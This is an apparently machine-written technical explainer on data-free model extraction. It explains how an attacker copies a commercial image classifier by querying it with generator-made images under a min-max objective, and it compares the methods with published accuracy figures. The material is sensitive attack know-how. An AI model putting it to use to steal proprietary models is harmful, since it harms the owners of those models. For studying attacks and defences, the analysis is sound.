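# The min-max objective in data-free model extraction: generator, discriminator and training stability

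## Copying a model through its predictions

Model extraction is copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing inside it. The model usually belongs to a commercial prediction service. For example, a company trains an image classifier at some expense and charges for access, and a customer collects enough of its predictions to train a second classifier that behaves much like the first. The model under attack is called the victim (or target or teacher), and the copy is called the student (or clone or substitute).

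In data-free model extraction, the attacker has no images to send to the victim, so another neural network, the generator, makes them from random noise. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the student's predictions differ from the victim's, and trains the student to match the victim's predictions. The first victims were image classifiers, but the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the method as "no longer vision-only".

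### What the victim gives away

A classifier with $K$ classes ends by computing $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change these probabilities, so they determine the logits only up to an added constant.

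*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of access to a model's predictions, from the name of the top class alone up to the raw logits. Data-free work mostly deals with two of them: soft labels, where the victim returns all the class probabilities, and hard labels, where it returns only the top class. In the example above, the hard label is "class 1", and the attacker never finds out that class 2 came second. Jagielski and colleagues also copied a classifier with 1,000 classes and found that the five highest probabilities worked about as well as the full list.

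Each input the attacker sends is a query, and the query budget is the maximum number the attacker can send. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) gives two reasons to keep it small: the service may charge for every answer, and a large number of queries may expose the attacker. Neither reason applies to a model that ships inside a phone. Attackers can typically query on-device models without limit and at no extra cost, according to *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Cake Lab's project page for a data-free extraction attack.

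### Distillation, and what the attacker lacks

Training one network on the outputs of another began as a way of making models smaller. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) called this distillation. A large network labels a set of inputs, called the transfer set, and a small network trains to reproduce those labels. This works well because the labels are soft, meaning that they give a probability for every class. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the probability of its being a carrot. These ratios carry information about how the large network generalises, which a hard label omits because it gives only a single class.

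Such small probabilities barely affect the training loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits of both networks by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. At $T = 5$ the three probabilities in the example above become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so the lower-ranked classes have more effect on the loss. For very large $T$, if the logits for each input average zero, training amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits.

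Hinton and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show how much a small network can learn from a large one's soft labels. The large network made 67 test errors. The small one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The small network trained without them misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they raised a single parameter, the bias for that class. So a student can learn a class from inputs that do not belong to it, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to train on synthetic images. However, Hinton and colleagues chose the correction by looking at test performance, and an attacker with no real data has no test set.

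Whoever distils a model normally owns it, and so has its weights and often its training data. An extraction attacker has neither. Lacking the weights hardly affects the student's training, because the victim's outputs do not depend on the student's parameters and the attacker can treat them as fixed labels. It matters much more for the generator, which needs the victim's gradients to determine how to change an image so that the student and victim disagree more. Without the data, the attacker has nothing to put in the transfer set. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020), one of the first data-free attacks on complex image classifiers, groups methods by whether they need the weights or the data. Data-free distillation needs the weights but no data, while earlier extraction attacks needed some data but not the weights. MAZE needs neither, though it assumes the victim returns soft labels.

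### Two aims and two measures

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for copying a model. A thief wants a copy that does the same job, either to avoid paying for the service or to make money from the copy. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy whose weights they can see, to help them prepare another attack on the victim model. That attack could be adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the victim misclassifies them, or membership inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data.

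The motives call for different measures. Write $V(x)$ and $S(x)$ for the class probabilities that victim and student give for an input $x$, and let $y$ be the true class. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\arg\max S(x) = y\right], \qquad \text{agreement} = \Pr_{x}\left[\arg\max S(x) = \arg\max V(x)\right]$$

Papers usually call agreement with the victim fidelity, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) still separates it from accuracy. A thief is happy with a student that corrects the victim's mistakes, but an attacker doing reconnaissance wants the student to reproduce them. Accuracy and fidelity constrain each other only loosely. A student that agrees with a 95.5% accurate victim on 97% of test images could have an accuracy anywhere from 92.5% to 98.5%, depending on how often each model is right on the remaining 3%.

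Agreement also depends heavily on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the same extraction on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), using the same labelled queries and changing only the random seeds. Agreement was 93.4% on test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on uniformly random pixels. Fixing the seeds too, which left only the graphics processor's non-determinism, raised agreement on test images to just 93.7%. They conclude that learning from labels cannot produce an exact copy, which seems right. However, the 93.4% figure comes from a task on which the models were about 90% accurate, and it is not a general upper limit. Elsewhere in the same paper, a copy of a house-number classifier reaches 97.6% agreement on test images.

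Data-free papers tend to blur the distinction between agreement with the victim and accuracy. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) state their goal as agreement with the victim on its own private domain, but report accuracy on the victim's test set, often as a fraction of the victim's accuracy. The attacker can compute neither the agreement nor the accuracy. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) point out in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* that an attacker without realistic data therefore cannot tell which version of the student to keep when its accuracy swings up and down during the attack.

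### Why do without data at all?

The obvious way to get queries is to use existing images. *DiMEx* (2026) traces the field from early attacks such as Knockoff Nets, which sent the victim public images resembling its training data, to generators that synthesise queries from scratch. Truong and colleagues tested how closely the public images have to resemble the training data.

They trained one victim on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and another on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). They then tried to copy each victim by querying it with other datasets, using at most 50,000 distinct images per attempt. The student trained on the victim's soft labels, and the experimenters searched over four temperatures and two learning-rate schedules. CIFAR-100 comes from the same large image collection as CIFAR-10 but has a hundred different classes. The MNIST digits were the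 worst match for the CIFAR-10 victim because they are grey and slightly smaller, and the experimenters had to rescale them and repeat them across the three colour channels. The last row is pure noise from a normal distribution.

| Source of the queries | Accuracy of the copy, CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | Accuracy of the copy, SVHN victim (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
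| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| SVHN, first five digit classes only | not applicable | 96.1% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

The student's accuracy in copying the CIFAR-10 victim depends heavily on the source of the query images. CIFAR-100 images lower it by two percentage points and house numbers (SVHN) by nearly 29, while noise leaves the student at chance level for ten classes. The SVHN and MNIST results are the best from any setting tried, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain them. Truong and colleagues also blended CIFAR-10 images with surrogate images pixel by pixel, and the copy became less accurate as the surrogate's share grew. Kariyappa and colleagues independently found that noise works poorly. Their noise-trained copies reached about a tenth of the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs.

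The SVHN results are quite different. A student trained on photographs of animals and vehicles copies the digit classifier almost perfectly, and one trained on noise alone reaches 84.1%. Truong and colleagues suggest that digit recognition is an easier task, with simpler internal representations that a student can learn from almost any input, but they do not test this hypothesis further. Because noise alone reaches 84% on SVHN, a score of 95% there is much weaker evidence that a data-free attack works than a score of 88% on CIFAR-10.

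The experiment shows a need for data-free methods only against some victim models. Anyone attacking a classifier of everyday photographs can easily find unlabelled photographs, and the CIFAR-100 row suggests these would work nearly as well as the victim's own training data. The case for data-free methods therefore depends on victims whose inputs don't resemble any public data. Truong and colleagues argue that these are often the most valuable models, because their value comes from the rarity of the data. They also guess that collecting a good surrogate set may cost almost as much as training from scratch, but they give no cost figures.

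An attacker without real images also needs far more queries. Jagielski and colleagues had the victim's training images but not their labels, and used a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. They needed 250 queries to train a CIFAR-10 student to 88.0% accuracy. Truong and colleagues' data-free attack used 20 million queries to reach 88.1%. The victims had different architectures but similar accuracy, and these differences are far too small to explain the 80,000-fold gap in queries.

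### From the ordinary GAN to the attack loop

The generator comes from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way of producing new data that resemble a given collection. Two networks train against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real collection, whose distribution is $p_{\text{data}}$, rather than from the generator. The two share one objective, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

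$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They prove that with unlimited capacity the game has a single solution, where the generator reproduces the real distribution and the discriminator returns one half for every image. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover actual networks, which have a finite number of parameters. The collection of real images stays fixed during training, so the generator's target does not change.

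Data-free extraction uses a generator, as a GAN does, but no real images. The victim and student together replace the discriminator. The images that expose a disagreement change whenever the student improves, so the generator, as Truong and colleagues put it, "chases a moving target". One pass through their attack on CIFAR-10 starts with a batch of 256 random noise vectors, which the generator turns into colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker sends the images to the victim, which returns its class probabilities, and also runs them through the student. A disagreement loss then reduces the two sets of predictions to a single number, which is large when they differ.

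The attacker uses that number to update both networks. Gradient descent adjusts the student's weights to lower it. The generator's weights are adjusted to raise it, which requires the attacker to estimate the missing gradient from additional queries. Truong and colleagues make one generator update for every five student updates and draw fresh noise each time, so the two kinds of update do not share a batch. The loop runs until the query budget is used up, and the attacker keeps the student. The images used to train it need not look like anything recognizable. Near the end of the CIFAR-10 attack, Truong and colleagues saw no similarity between the generator's output and the victim's training set.

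## The min-max objective and what solving it would guarantee

The attack's two updates push the same disagreement loss in opposite directions, and Truong and colleagues write them as a single objective:

$$\min_{S} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(V(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\right]$$

Here $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from random noise $z$, and $V$ and $S$ give the victim's and the student's outputs for that image. The disagreement loss $\mathcal{L}$ is zero when the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ averages it over the noise. The minimum is over the student's weights and the maximum is over the generator's.

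The inner problem is to find, for a fixed student, the generator that produces the largest average disagreement with the victim. The outer problem is to find the student whose largest disagreement is smallest, so the objective ranks students by their worst case. A student that matches the victim almost everywhere still scores 0.9 if it differs by 0.9 on a few strange images that some generator can produce. The generated images stand in for the victim's private data, which the attacker can't sample.

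Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about which player maximises the loss. In their overview, as in the formula, the student minimises and the generator maximises, but a later sentence swaps the two. Their pseudocode also subtracts the gradient of the loss from the generator's weights, as it does for the student. Taken literally, that would train the generator to make images on which the student already agrees with the victim, so the student would learn little from them. The formula is correct, and the slip may come from the GAN objective, in which the generator minimises. Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, avoid the confusion by having the generator minimise the negative of the loss, which is the same as maximising it.

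In practice nobody solves the inner problem exactly, because that would mean retraining the generator to convergence after every change to the student. The attacker alternates small steps instead. With weights $\theta_G$ and $\theta_S$, a learning rate $\eta$ for each network, and $\mathcal{L}$ now standing for the average loss over a batch, the two updates are

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \eta_G \nabla_{\theta_G}\mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_S \leftarrow \theta_S - \eta_S \nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}$$

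The attacker freezes each network while updating the other, and has to tune the ratio between the two kinds of step.

*Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (Qu, Wang and Xiao, 2021) presents the objective as two problems, one for the student and one for the generator, each with the other network held fixed. A pair of networks that solves both problems is a saddle point, where neither network can improve its result by changing alone. If the student can reproduce the victim exactly, then $S = V$ paired with any generator is a saddle point with zero loss.

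### Origins in distillation

The objective was first used to compress models rather than steal them. In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, Micaelli and Storkey (2019) wanted to distil a teacher network whose training data was unavailable. They had the teacher's weights, so they could compute the generator's gradient exactly. Each round of their algorithm takes one generator step, then ten student steps on the same batch of images.

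A toy problem with three classes in two dimensions illustrates the idea. The training points are moved directly, without a generator. They start far from the real data and tend to move along the decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, because the student is most likely to be wrong there. Once the student's boundaries line up with the teacher's, some points drift away and reach separate pockets that the student has missed.

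On CIFAR-10, they distilled a teacher with 2.2 million parameters and 94.7% accuracy into a student with 0.2 million parameters. The student reached 83.7%, compared with 91.0% when they trained the same architecture on the real labelled images. On SVHN, the student reached 94.1%, close to the 95.9% they got by distilling with the full training set. An extraction attacker could not quite repeat this even with exact gradients, because the student's loss included a term comparing its internal activations with the teacher's. Without that term, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by about two points on average.

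*Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two-player scheme but measures disagreement by the absolute difference between the networks' outputs. The method takes five student steps for each generator step and draws fresh noise each time. The classification experiments compare the generator with other sources of images. The "related" images are house numbers for the MNIST teacher and STL-10 photographs for the other three teachers. The "unrelated" images are pictures of clothing for MNIST and street scenes for the rest.

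| Images used to train the student | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 98.8% | 93.9% | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Related dataset | 96.0% | 91.2% | 69.0% | 74.8% |
| Unrelated dataset | 95.7% | 44.5% | 13.3% | 35.2% |
| Random noise | 74.7% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial generator | 98.3% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 73.5% |
| *Teacher's own accuracy* | *98.9%* | *95.5%* | *77.5%* | *76.6%* |

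On CIFAR-10, a student trained on noise stays at chance. The generator also starts from noise, but a student trained on its output reaches 93.3%, only 0.6 points below distillation with the original data. On CIFAR-100 the gap is 5.6 points, and training on the related photographs works slightly better than training on the generator's output.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Fang and colleagues record the highest accuracy each run reached and average it over five runs. Finding that peak requires test images. They also had exact gradients. Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of teacher and student, but without access to the teacher's weights. That lack of access may account for much of the five-point difference, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

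Kariyappa et al. and Truong et al. then applied the objective to victim models that can only be queried, replacing the exact gradient with an estimate. The formula has hardly changed since, and Lyu, Zhang et al. (2026) still start from it in their work on distillation, *Close Shortcut Wins Long*.

### Does the worst case bound the average?

Fang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for training on the images where the networks disagree most. They define the true discrepancy between teacher $V$ and student $S$ as the average disagreement over all possible inputs, each equally likely:

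$$\mathcal{D}^* = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{uniform}}\left[\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert V(x) - S(x)\rVert_1\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. If $\mathcal{D}^*$ is zero, the two networks compute the same function, although networks that aren't continuous could still differ on a set of inputs with zero probability. The space of images is far too large to estimate $\mathcal{D}^*$ well by sampling.

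Now suppose a generator always produces "hard" samples, meaning inputs with relatively large disagreement. Call its average disagreement $\mathcal{D}^h$. The uniform average includes many easy inputs as well as hard ones, so

$$\mathcal{D}^h > \mathcal{D}^*$$

Lowering $\mathcal{D}^h$ therefore lowers an upper bound on $\mathcal{D}^*$. The inequality holds as long as the samples are hard, but training the student on them makes them easy.

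In an example with only three possible inputs, the disagreements are at first 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so the generator produces only the second input. The student then trains on that input. Since all its predictions depend on the same weights, its outputs for the other two inputs change as well.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Average over all inputs | Disagreement on the generator's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
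| Before the student trains | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After the student trains | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.217 | 0.05 |

Before training, the measured disagreement of 0.4 is a valid upper bound on the average of 0.2. After training, the measured disagreement is 0.05, which is below the average of 0.217, so it is no longer an upper bound. It becomes one again once the generator moves to the first or third input, where the disagreement is 0.3.

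The attacker sees the loss fall to an eighth of its earlier value, even though the average disagreement has risen slightly. The worst case improved from 0.4 to 0.3, so the student is better by the min-max standard, but by much less than the fall in loss suggests. A low loss during training could mean that the student matches the victim, or that the generator hasn't found the remaining disagreements yet.

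Fang and colleagues recognise that hard samples become easy, so they alternate the two stages. But one gradient step doesn't guarantee that the generator's new images are harder than average. The step follows the slope of the loss at the images the generator currently makes, and a region of disagreement elsewhere doesn't affect that slope. Micaelli and Storkey's toy points did reach such regions, but in two dimensions, where the search is far easier than over images with 3,072 colour values.

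There is also a question of whether $\mathcal{D}^*$ is the right thing to bound. Almost every image in a uniform sample is static, so two networks could agree on nearly all of them and still disagree on every photograph. The noise row in Fang and colleagues' table suggests as much, since a student that trained only on noise classified CIFAR-10 photographs at chance. An exact solution of the inner problem would give something more useful. If the generator could find the largest disagreement over all inputs, that number would bound the average over any collection of images, including the victim's private data:

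$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{real}}\left[\mathcal{L}(V(x), S(x))\right] \;\le\; \max_x \mathcal{L}(V(x), S(x))$$

The min-max objective has a stronger justification than Fang and colleagues give, but only if the generator finds the true maximum.

### What an exact solution would give

Fang and colleagues write that training ideally reaches a balance point where the student has learned every hard sample and is functionally identical to the teacher. This holds if the student can represent the teacher's function, the generator can produce every possible input, and the search finds the global optimum.

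With a real generator the second condition fails. Truong and colleagues' generator has three convolutional layers and can produce only some of the possible images, however they set its weights. Write $\mathcal{X}_G$ for the set of images that at least one setting of the weights can produce. If the min-max loss is zero, then

$$S(x) = V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}_G$$

and the formula places no constraint on the student outside $\mathcal{X}_G$.

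The min-max solution covers every generator with the same architecture, whereas zero loss for one generator shows only that the student matches the victim on that generator's images. An attacker who stops when the query budget runs out has only an approximate match on the final generator's images.

### From generated images to real ones

An attacker cares about real images, and whether agreement carries over to them depends on how far they are from the generated ones. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, a paper on defending against extraction, put a bound on the difference. Let $P$ be the distribution of real inputs and $P_G$ the distribution of generated ones. Then

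$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\mathcal{L}(V(x), S(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_G}\left[\mathcal{L}(V(x), S(x))\right]\right| \;\le\; 2\rho\Lambda\, W_1(P, P_G)$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move to become the real ones. $\Lambda$ limits how quickly either network's output can change as the image changes, and $\rho$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the outputs. The idea of the proof is that if a real image is close to a generated one, each network's output is similar on both, so the networks disagree by a similar amount on both.

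The bound is correct, but it is probably far too loose to reassure an attacker. For CIFAR-sized images with colour values between −1 and 1, if generated images typically differ from their real partners by 0.5 per value, the distance between them is $0.5 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 28$. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the summed absolute difference between two sets of probabilities, $\rho$ is 1 and the loss can never exceed 2. The bound falls below this maximum only if $\Lambda$ is below about 0.036, which would mean that moving an image by one unit of distance barely changes the prediction. Ordinary image classifiers are much more sensitive than that, which is why adversarial examples exist.

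*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Its bound on the student's generalisation error also contains a term for the mismatch between real data and artificial training data.

Agreement often carries over even though theory doesn't guarantee it. Micaelli and Storkey considered the risk that their generator would mostly produce inputs from regions where the teacher never trained and its outputs are meaningless. They found that CIFAR-10 networks assign most uniform noise to two classes, bird and frog, which suggests that there are few decision boundaries far from real images. A student can quickly learn to predict "bird" or "frog" there, and the generator then has to find disagreement elsewhere. On this account, the maximisation pushes the generator towards regions with many boundaries, which happen to lie nearer the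 real data. This plausibly explains why the generator succeeds where noise fails, but the explanation depends on how trained networks behave and not on anything in the objective.

They also measured how closely the student's and teacher's boundaries match near real images. They took test images that both networks classified alike and altered each one step by step until the student assigned it to another class. At every step they compared the probabilities the two networks gave to that new class. On SVHN the average difference was 0.09 for the student trained with the generator and 0.64 for a student distilled on real data. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.22 and 0.68. The generator-trained student matched the teacher's boundaries much more closely, even though on SVHN it was slightly less accurate than a student distilled on the full training set. This closer match matters to an attacker who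 wants to use the copy to prepare adversarial examples.

When researchers have the teacher's weights, they can use more than its outputs. According to *Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026), most recent distillation methods also use batch-normalisation statistics, the averages and variances of internal features that some networks store during training. These give the generator some information about the real data. He, Chu and colleagues find that existing methods fall well short of real-data training when the teacher has no batch-normalisation layers. An extraction attacker never sees these statistics, whatever the victim's architecture.

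### Students with a different architecture

The attacker usually doesn't know the victim's architecture, so the student may be unable to reproduce the victim exactly. The smallest achievable worst-case disagreement is then above zero, and the student that achieves it may not be the best copy on real data. Suppose one student has disagreements of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on three inputs, and another has 0, 0 and 0.5. The first is better under the min-max objective, because its largest disagreement is 0.2 rather than 0.5. But the second has the lower average, and if only the first two inputs occur in real data, it matches the victim exactly on all real data.

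Experiments show that the student's architecture matters a great deal, often for reasons other than capacity. Micaelli and Storkey distilled the same CIFAR-10 teacher into two students of similar size. The 16-layer student reached 89.7% accuracy, and the 40-layer student reached 86.6%. Both architectures exceed 93% when trained on real labelled images, so both have the capacity to do better than they did with adversarial training.

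Cheng and colleagues ran Truong and colleagues' attack against a ResNet-34 victim with three different students, using 20 million queries for CIFAR-10 and 200 million for CIFAR-100. These are the results with no defence in place:

| Student architecture | CIFAR-10 (victim 94.9%) | CIFAR-100 (victim 76.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 58.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.2% | 28.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.9% | 27.3% |

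ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of the victim, while MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 are different designs. On CIFAR-100, changing the design halves the student's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also tested a different attack, DFMS-HL, which trains its generator to imitate a set of artificial images. With only hard labels and 10 million queries, it brought the same MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121 students to about 63% on CIFAR-100. Both architectures can evidently copy the victim far more accurately than they did under the min-max attack. Their low accuracy under that attack is therefore mostly due to the training, perhaps because the settings were tuned for a ResNet student.

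### No fixed distribution to recover

Solving the GAN objective yields a generator that reproduces the distribution of real images, and the user keeps that generator. In extraction, the generator has no fixed distribution to match. The best generator produces the images on which the current student matches the victim worst, so it changes with every student update. If the student matched the victim everywhere, the loss would be zero for all images and every generator would be equally good. The exact solution therefore determines the student, at least on $\mathcal{X}_G$, but not what the generator should produce.

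This explains why the images needn't look real. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a generator that should produce realistic samples as well as large disagreement, but only disagreement appears in the min-max formula. Qu and colleagues call the images from adversarial distillation abnormal samples. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, the generated points spread widely over the input space and towards the sparse region where the decision boundary lies. Qu and colleagues think this coverage is why the method works, but also that it uses samples inefficiently.

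The generator's images show its target changing during training. Micaelli and Storkey's generator began with coarse textures, and after about a tenth of the run most of its images were fine, high-frequency patterns that mean little to a person. Averaged over training, the teacher gave its top class a probability of about 0.8 on the generator's images and the student gave its own top class about 0.3, so the generator was mostly finding images that the teacher classified confidently and the student didn't. Nguyen and colleagues treat this continual change as a problem in itself and train their generator so that its output shifts less from one iteration to the next.

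The student's changes during training also affect the variety of the images. For a fixed student, the average disagreement can't exceed the disagreement on the single worst image, so an unrestricted generator could solve the inner problem exactly by turning every noise vector into that image. This kind of failure is called mode collapse in GANs. Fang and colleagues argue that their method corrects it automatically, because the student quickly learns the repeated image, disagreement falls, and the generator has to produce something else. They report that almost every generated image was different, and Micaelli and Storkey found that the predicted classes were nearly evenly spread.

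But the correction works only after the collapse has begun, and it doesn't ensure that every class gets equally useful images. Lyu and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 generator midway through training and found fairly clear content for birds and frogs but abstract noise for weaker classes. They attribute the imbalance to the teacher's uneven accuracy across classes. Micaelli and Storkey's networks also assigned most of the uniform noise to birds and frogs, so the two findings may be related.

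## What acts as the discriminator, and the other terms that shape the inputs

The min-max formula has no term for how realistic the generated images are or how evenly they cover the classes. Many methods add such terms to the generator's loss, usually computing them with a network they call the discriminator. In this literature, "discriminator" can mean the victim and student together, the victim alone, or a separate network that learns to tell real images from generated ones.

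The choice matters because the generator learns only from the gradient that the discriminator supplies. If $\ell(x)$ is the generator's loss for an image $x = G(z)$, one update of its weights is

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G - \eta_G \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_G}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x \ell(x)$$

The factor $\partial x / \partial \theta_G$ depends only on the generator. The discriminator contributes only $\nabla_x \ell(x)$, which gives how much the loss would change if any one colour value in the image rose slightly.

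### The victim and student together

Fang and colleagues treat the teacher and student jointly as the discriminator, and Truong and colleagues do the same with victim and student. The score is the disagreement between the two networks. If the disagreement loss is the summed absolute difference, the generator minimises its negative, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \ell(x) = -\sum_{i} \operatorname{sign}\big(V_i(x) - S_i(x)\big)\,\big(\nabla_x V_i(x) - \nabla_x S_i(x)\big)$$

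Suppose the victim gives an image a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and the student gives it 0.4. The "cat" term in the sum then changes the image to raise the victim's probability and lower the student's. A photograph and a patch of static have the same loss if each network gives the same output for both.

The comparison with a GAN is loose because half of this "discriminator", the victim model, never changes, and the other half, the student, trains to reduce the score.

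Fang and colleagues note that the part of the gradient that comes through the teacher is essential early in training, because the part that comes through a randomly initialised student doesn't help find hard samples. This is a problem for an extraction attacker, who can only estimate the teacher's part.

### The victim alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, use the teacher on its own as a fixed discriminator. Their method, DAFL, is for distillation. It trains a generator to make images that produce the same kind of response in the teacher as real images do. For a batch of $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the generator's loss has three terms:

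$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{one-hot}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \max_j V_j(x_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) \rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \bar{p}_j \log \bar{p}_j$$

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{one-hot}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

The one-hot term is small when the teacher is confident. It is 0.69 when the top class has a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when that probability is 0.9. In the activation term, $f(x)$ is the features that the teacher computes just before its last layer. Chen and colleagues expect real images to activate these features more strongly than noise does. In the class-entropy term, $\bar{p}_j$ is the average probability of class $j$ over the batch, and the term is lowest when all $K$ averages are equal.

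The one-hot term has no independent label to compare with, so its gradient changes each image to make the teacher more confident in the class it already predicts. A meaningless pattern can therefore score as well as a handwritten 7 if the teacher classifies it as a 7 with equal confidence. On MNIST, however, when Chen and colleagues averaged the generated images in each class, the averages had patterns similar to those of real digits.

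The generator in DAFL solves an ordinary minimisation problem with a fixed target, because the teacher's weights never change and the student doesn't appear in $\mathcal{L}_G$. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as adversarial, but it isn't a min-max game, and the student could even be trained after the generator has finished. This avoids the moving target of the min-max attack, but leaves the generator with no information about what the student still gets wrong. Fang and colleagues criticise DAFL for this lack of feedback. They also object that a teacher reduces an image to a handful of outputs, so a fixed test on those outputs is weak evidence of the image's quality.

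The published accuracies don't show which approach is better. With nearly identical teachers, DAFL reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 74.5% on CIFAR-100 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, while Fang and colleagues' method reached 93.3% and 67.7% in theirs. When Fang and colleagues ran the DAFL code, they got 88.5% and 61.4%, but they trained for 500 epochs rather than Chen and colleagues' 2,000, which may explain the gap.

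The fixed criterion does much worse on semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. Fang and colleagues tested this on CamVid, a set of road scenes, scoring the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. DAFL scored 0.010 and their own method 0.535. They attribute DAFL's low score to the one-hot term, which ignores the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels. They also froze the generator from a finished adversarial run and trained a new student on its images, which scored 0.460. The new student therefore kept most of the benefit without adversarial training of its own, although the generator had been trained adversarially.

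Chen and colleagues motivate DAFL with cases where the teacher's parameters and architecture may be unknown, but the method sends gradients through the teacher and reads its internal features, and an extraction attacker can do neither. An attacker with soft labels could estimate the gradients of the one-hot and class-entropy terms from queries, because these terms depend only on the returned probabilities. The attacker can't compute the activation term, because it depends on the teacher's internal features.

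The two kinds of score can also be combined. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Discriminator Adversarial Distillation for Data-free Model Compression*, call the fixed teacher one discriminator and the teacher-student pair another. The teacher's term compares its batch-normalisation statistics on generated images with those stored during training, and the pair's term measures the disagreement between teacher and student. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 67.6% accuracy with disagreement alone, 67.9% with the teacher's term alone and 75.0% with both.

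The gain of about seven points depends on careful tuning. Raising the weight on the teacher's term from 0.01 to 0.015 cut accuracy to 69.9%, and lowering it to 0.005 cut it to 69.5%. Someone without test images could not easily find the right weight. The result is also of little direct use for extraction, because the attacker cannot see the victim's stored statistics.

### A critic trained on a hundred real images

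A separate real/fake discriminator is the closest of the three to an ordinary GAN, and it needs images to serve as the real ones. Kariyappa and colleagues developed a version of their attack, MAZE-PD, for an attacker who has 100 random images from the victim's training set, or about 0.2% of it. ("PD" stands for partial data.)

Their discriminator is a Wasserstein critic. An ordinary discriminator returns a probability, but a critic $D$ returns any number, and it trains to give higher numbers to real images than to generated ones. The losses for the generator and the critic are

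$$\mathcal{L}_G = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) - \lambda D(x), \qquad x = G(z)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_D = D(G(z)) - D(x_{\text{real}}) + \big(\lVert \nabla_x D(x) \rVert_2 - 1\big)^2$$

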